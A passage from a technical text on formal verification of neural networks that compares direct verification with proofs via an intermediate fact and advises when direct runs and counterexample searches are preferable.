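| Reuse | Conflicts for narrower problems, and split trees after an update | S ⇒ B for every specification with the same output condition, and either half after an update to the other |
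| Checkability | One certificate, which may be very large | A certificate for each half, often smaller, and a check that S matches |
| What a failure shows | A counterexample proves the specification false, but a timeout gives little information | Which half failed, but not whether the specification is false |

Direct verification is better for small networks such as ACAS Xu, where a direct proof now usually takes less time than learning activation patterns. It is also better for checking a single specification on a network that fits in memory, because the search for S would not be reused for other specifications.

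Direct verification also makes sense when the specification may well be false. No suitable S exists for a false specification, so any time spent looking for one is wasted. False specifications are common in practice. In the 2026 competition, 37% of the problems that α,β-CROWN solved had counterexamples. Even someone who plans to use an intermediate fact should therefore start with a quick search for counterexamples and a short direct run, and look for S only if both are inconclusive.
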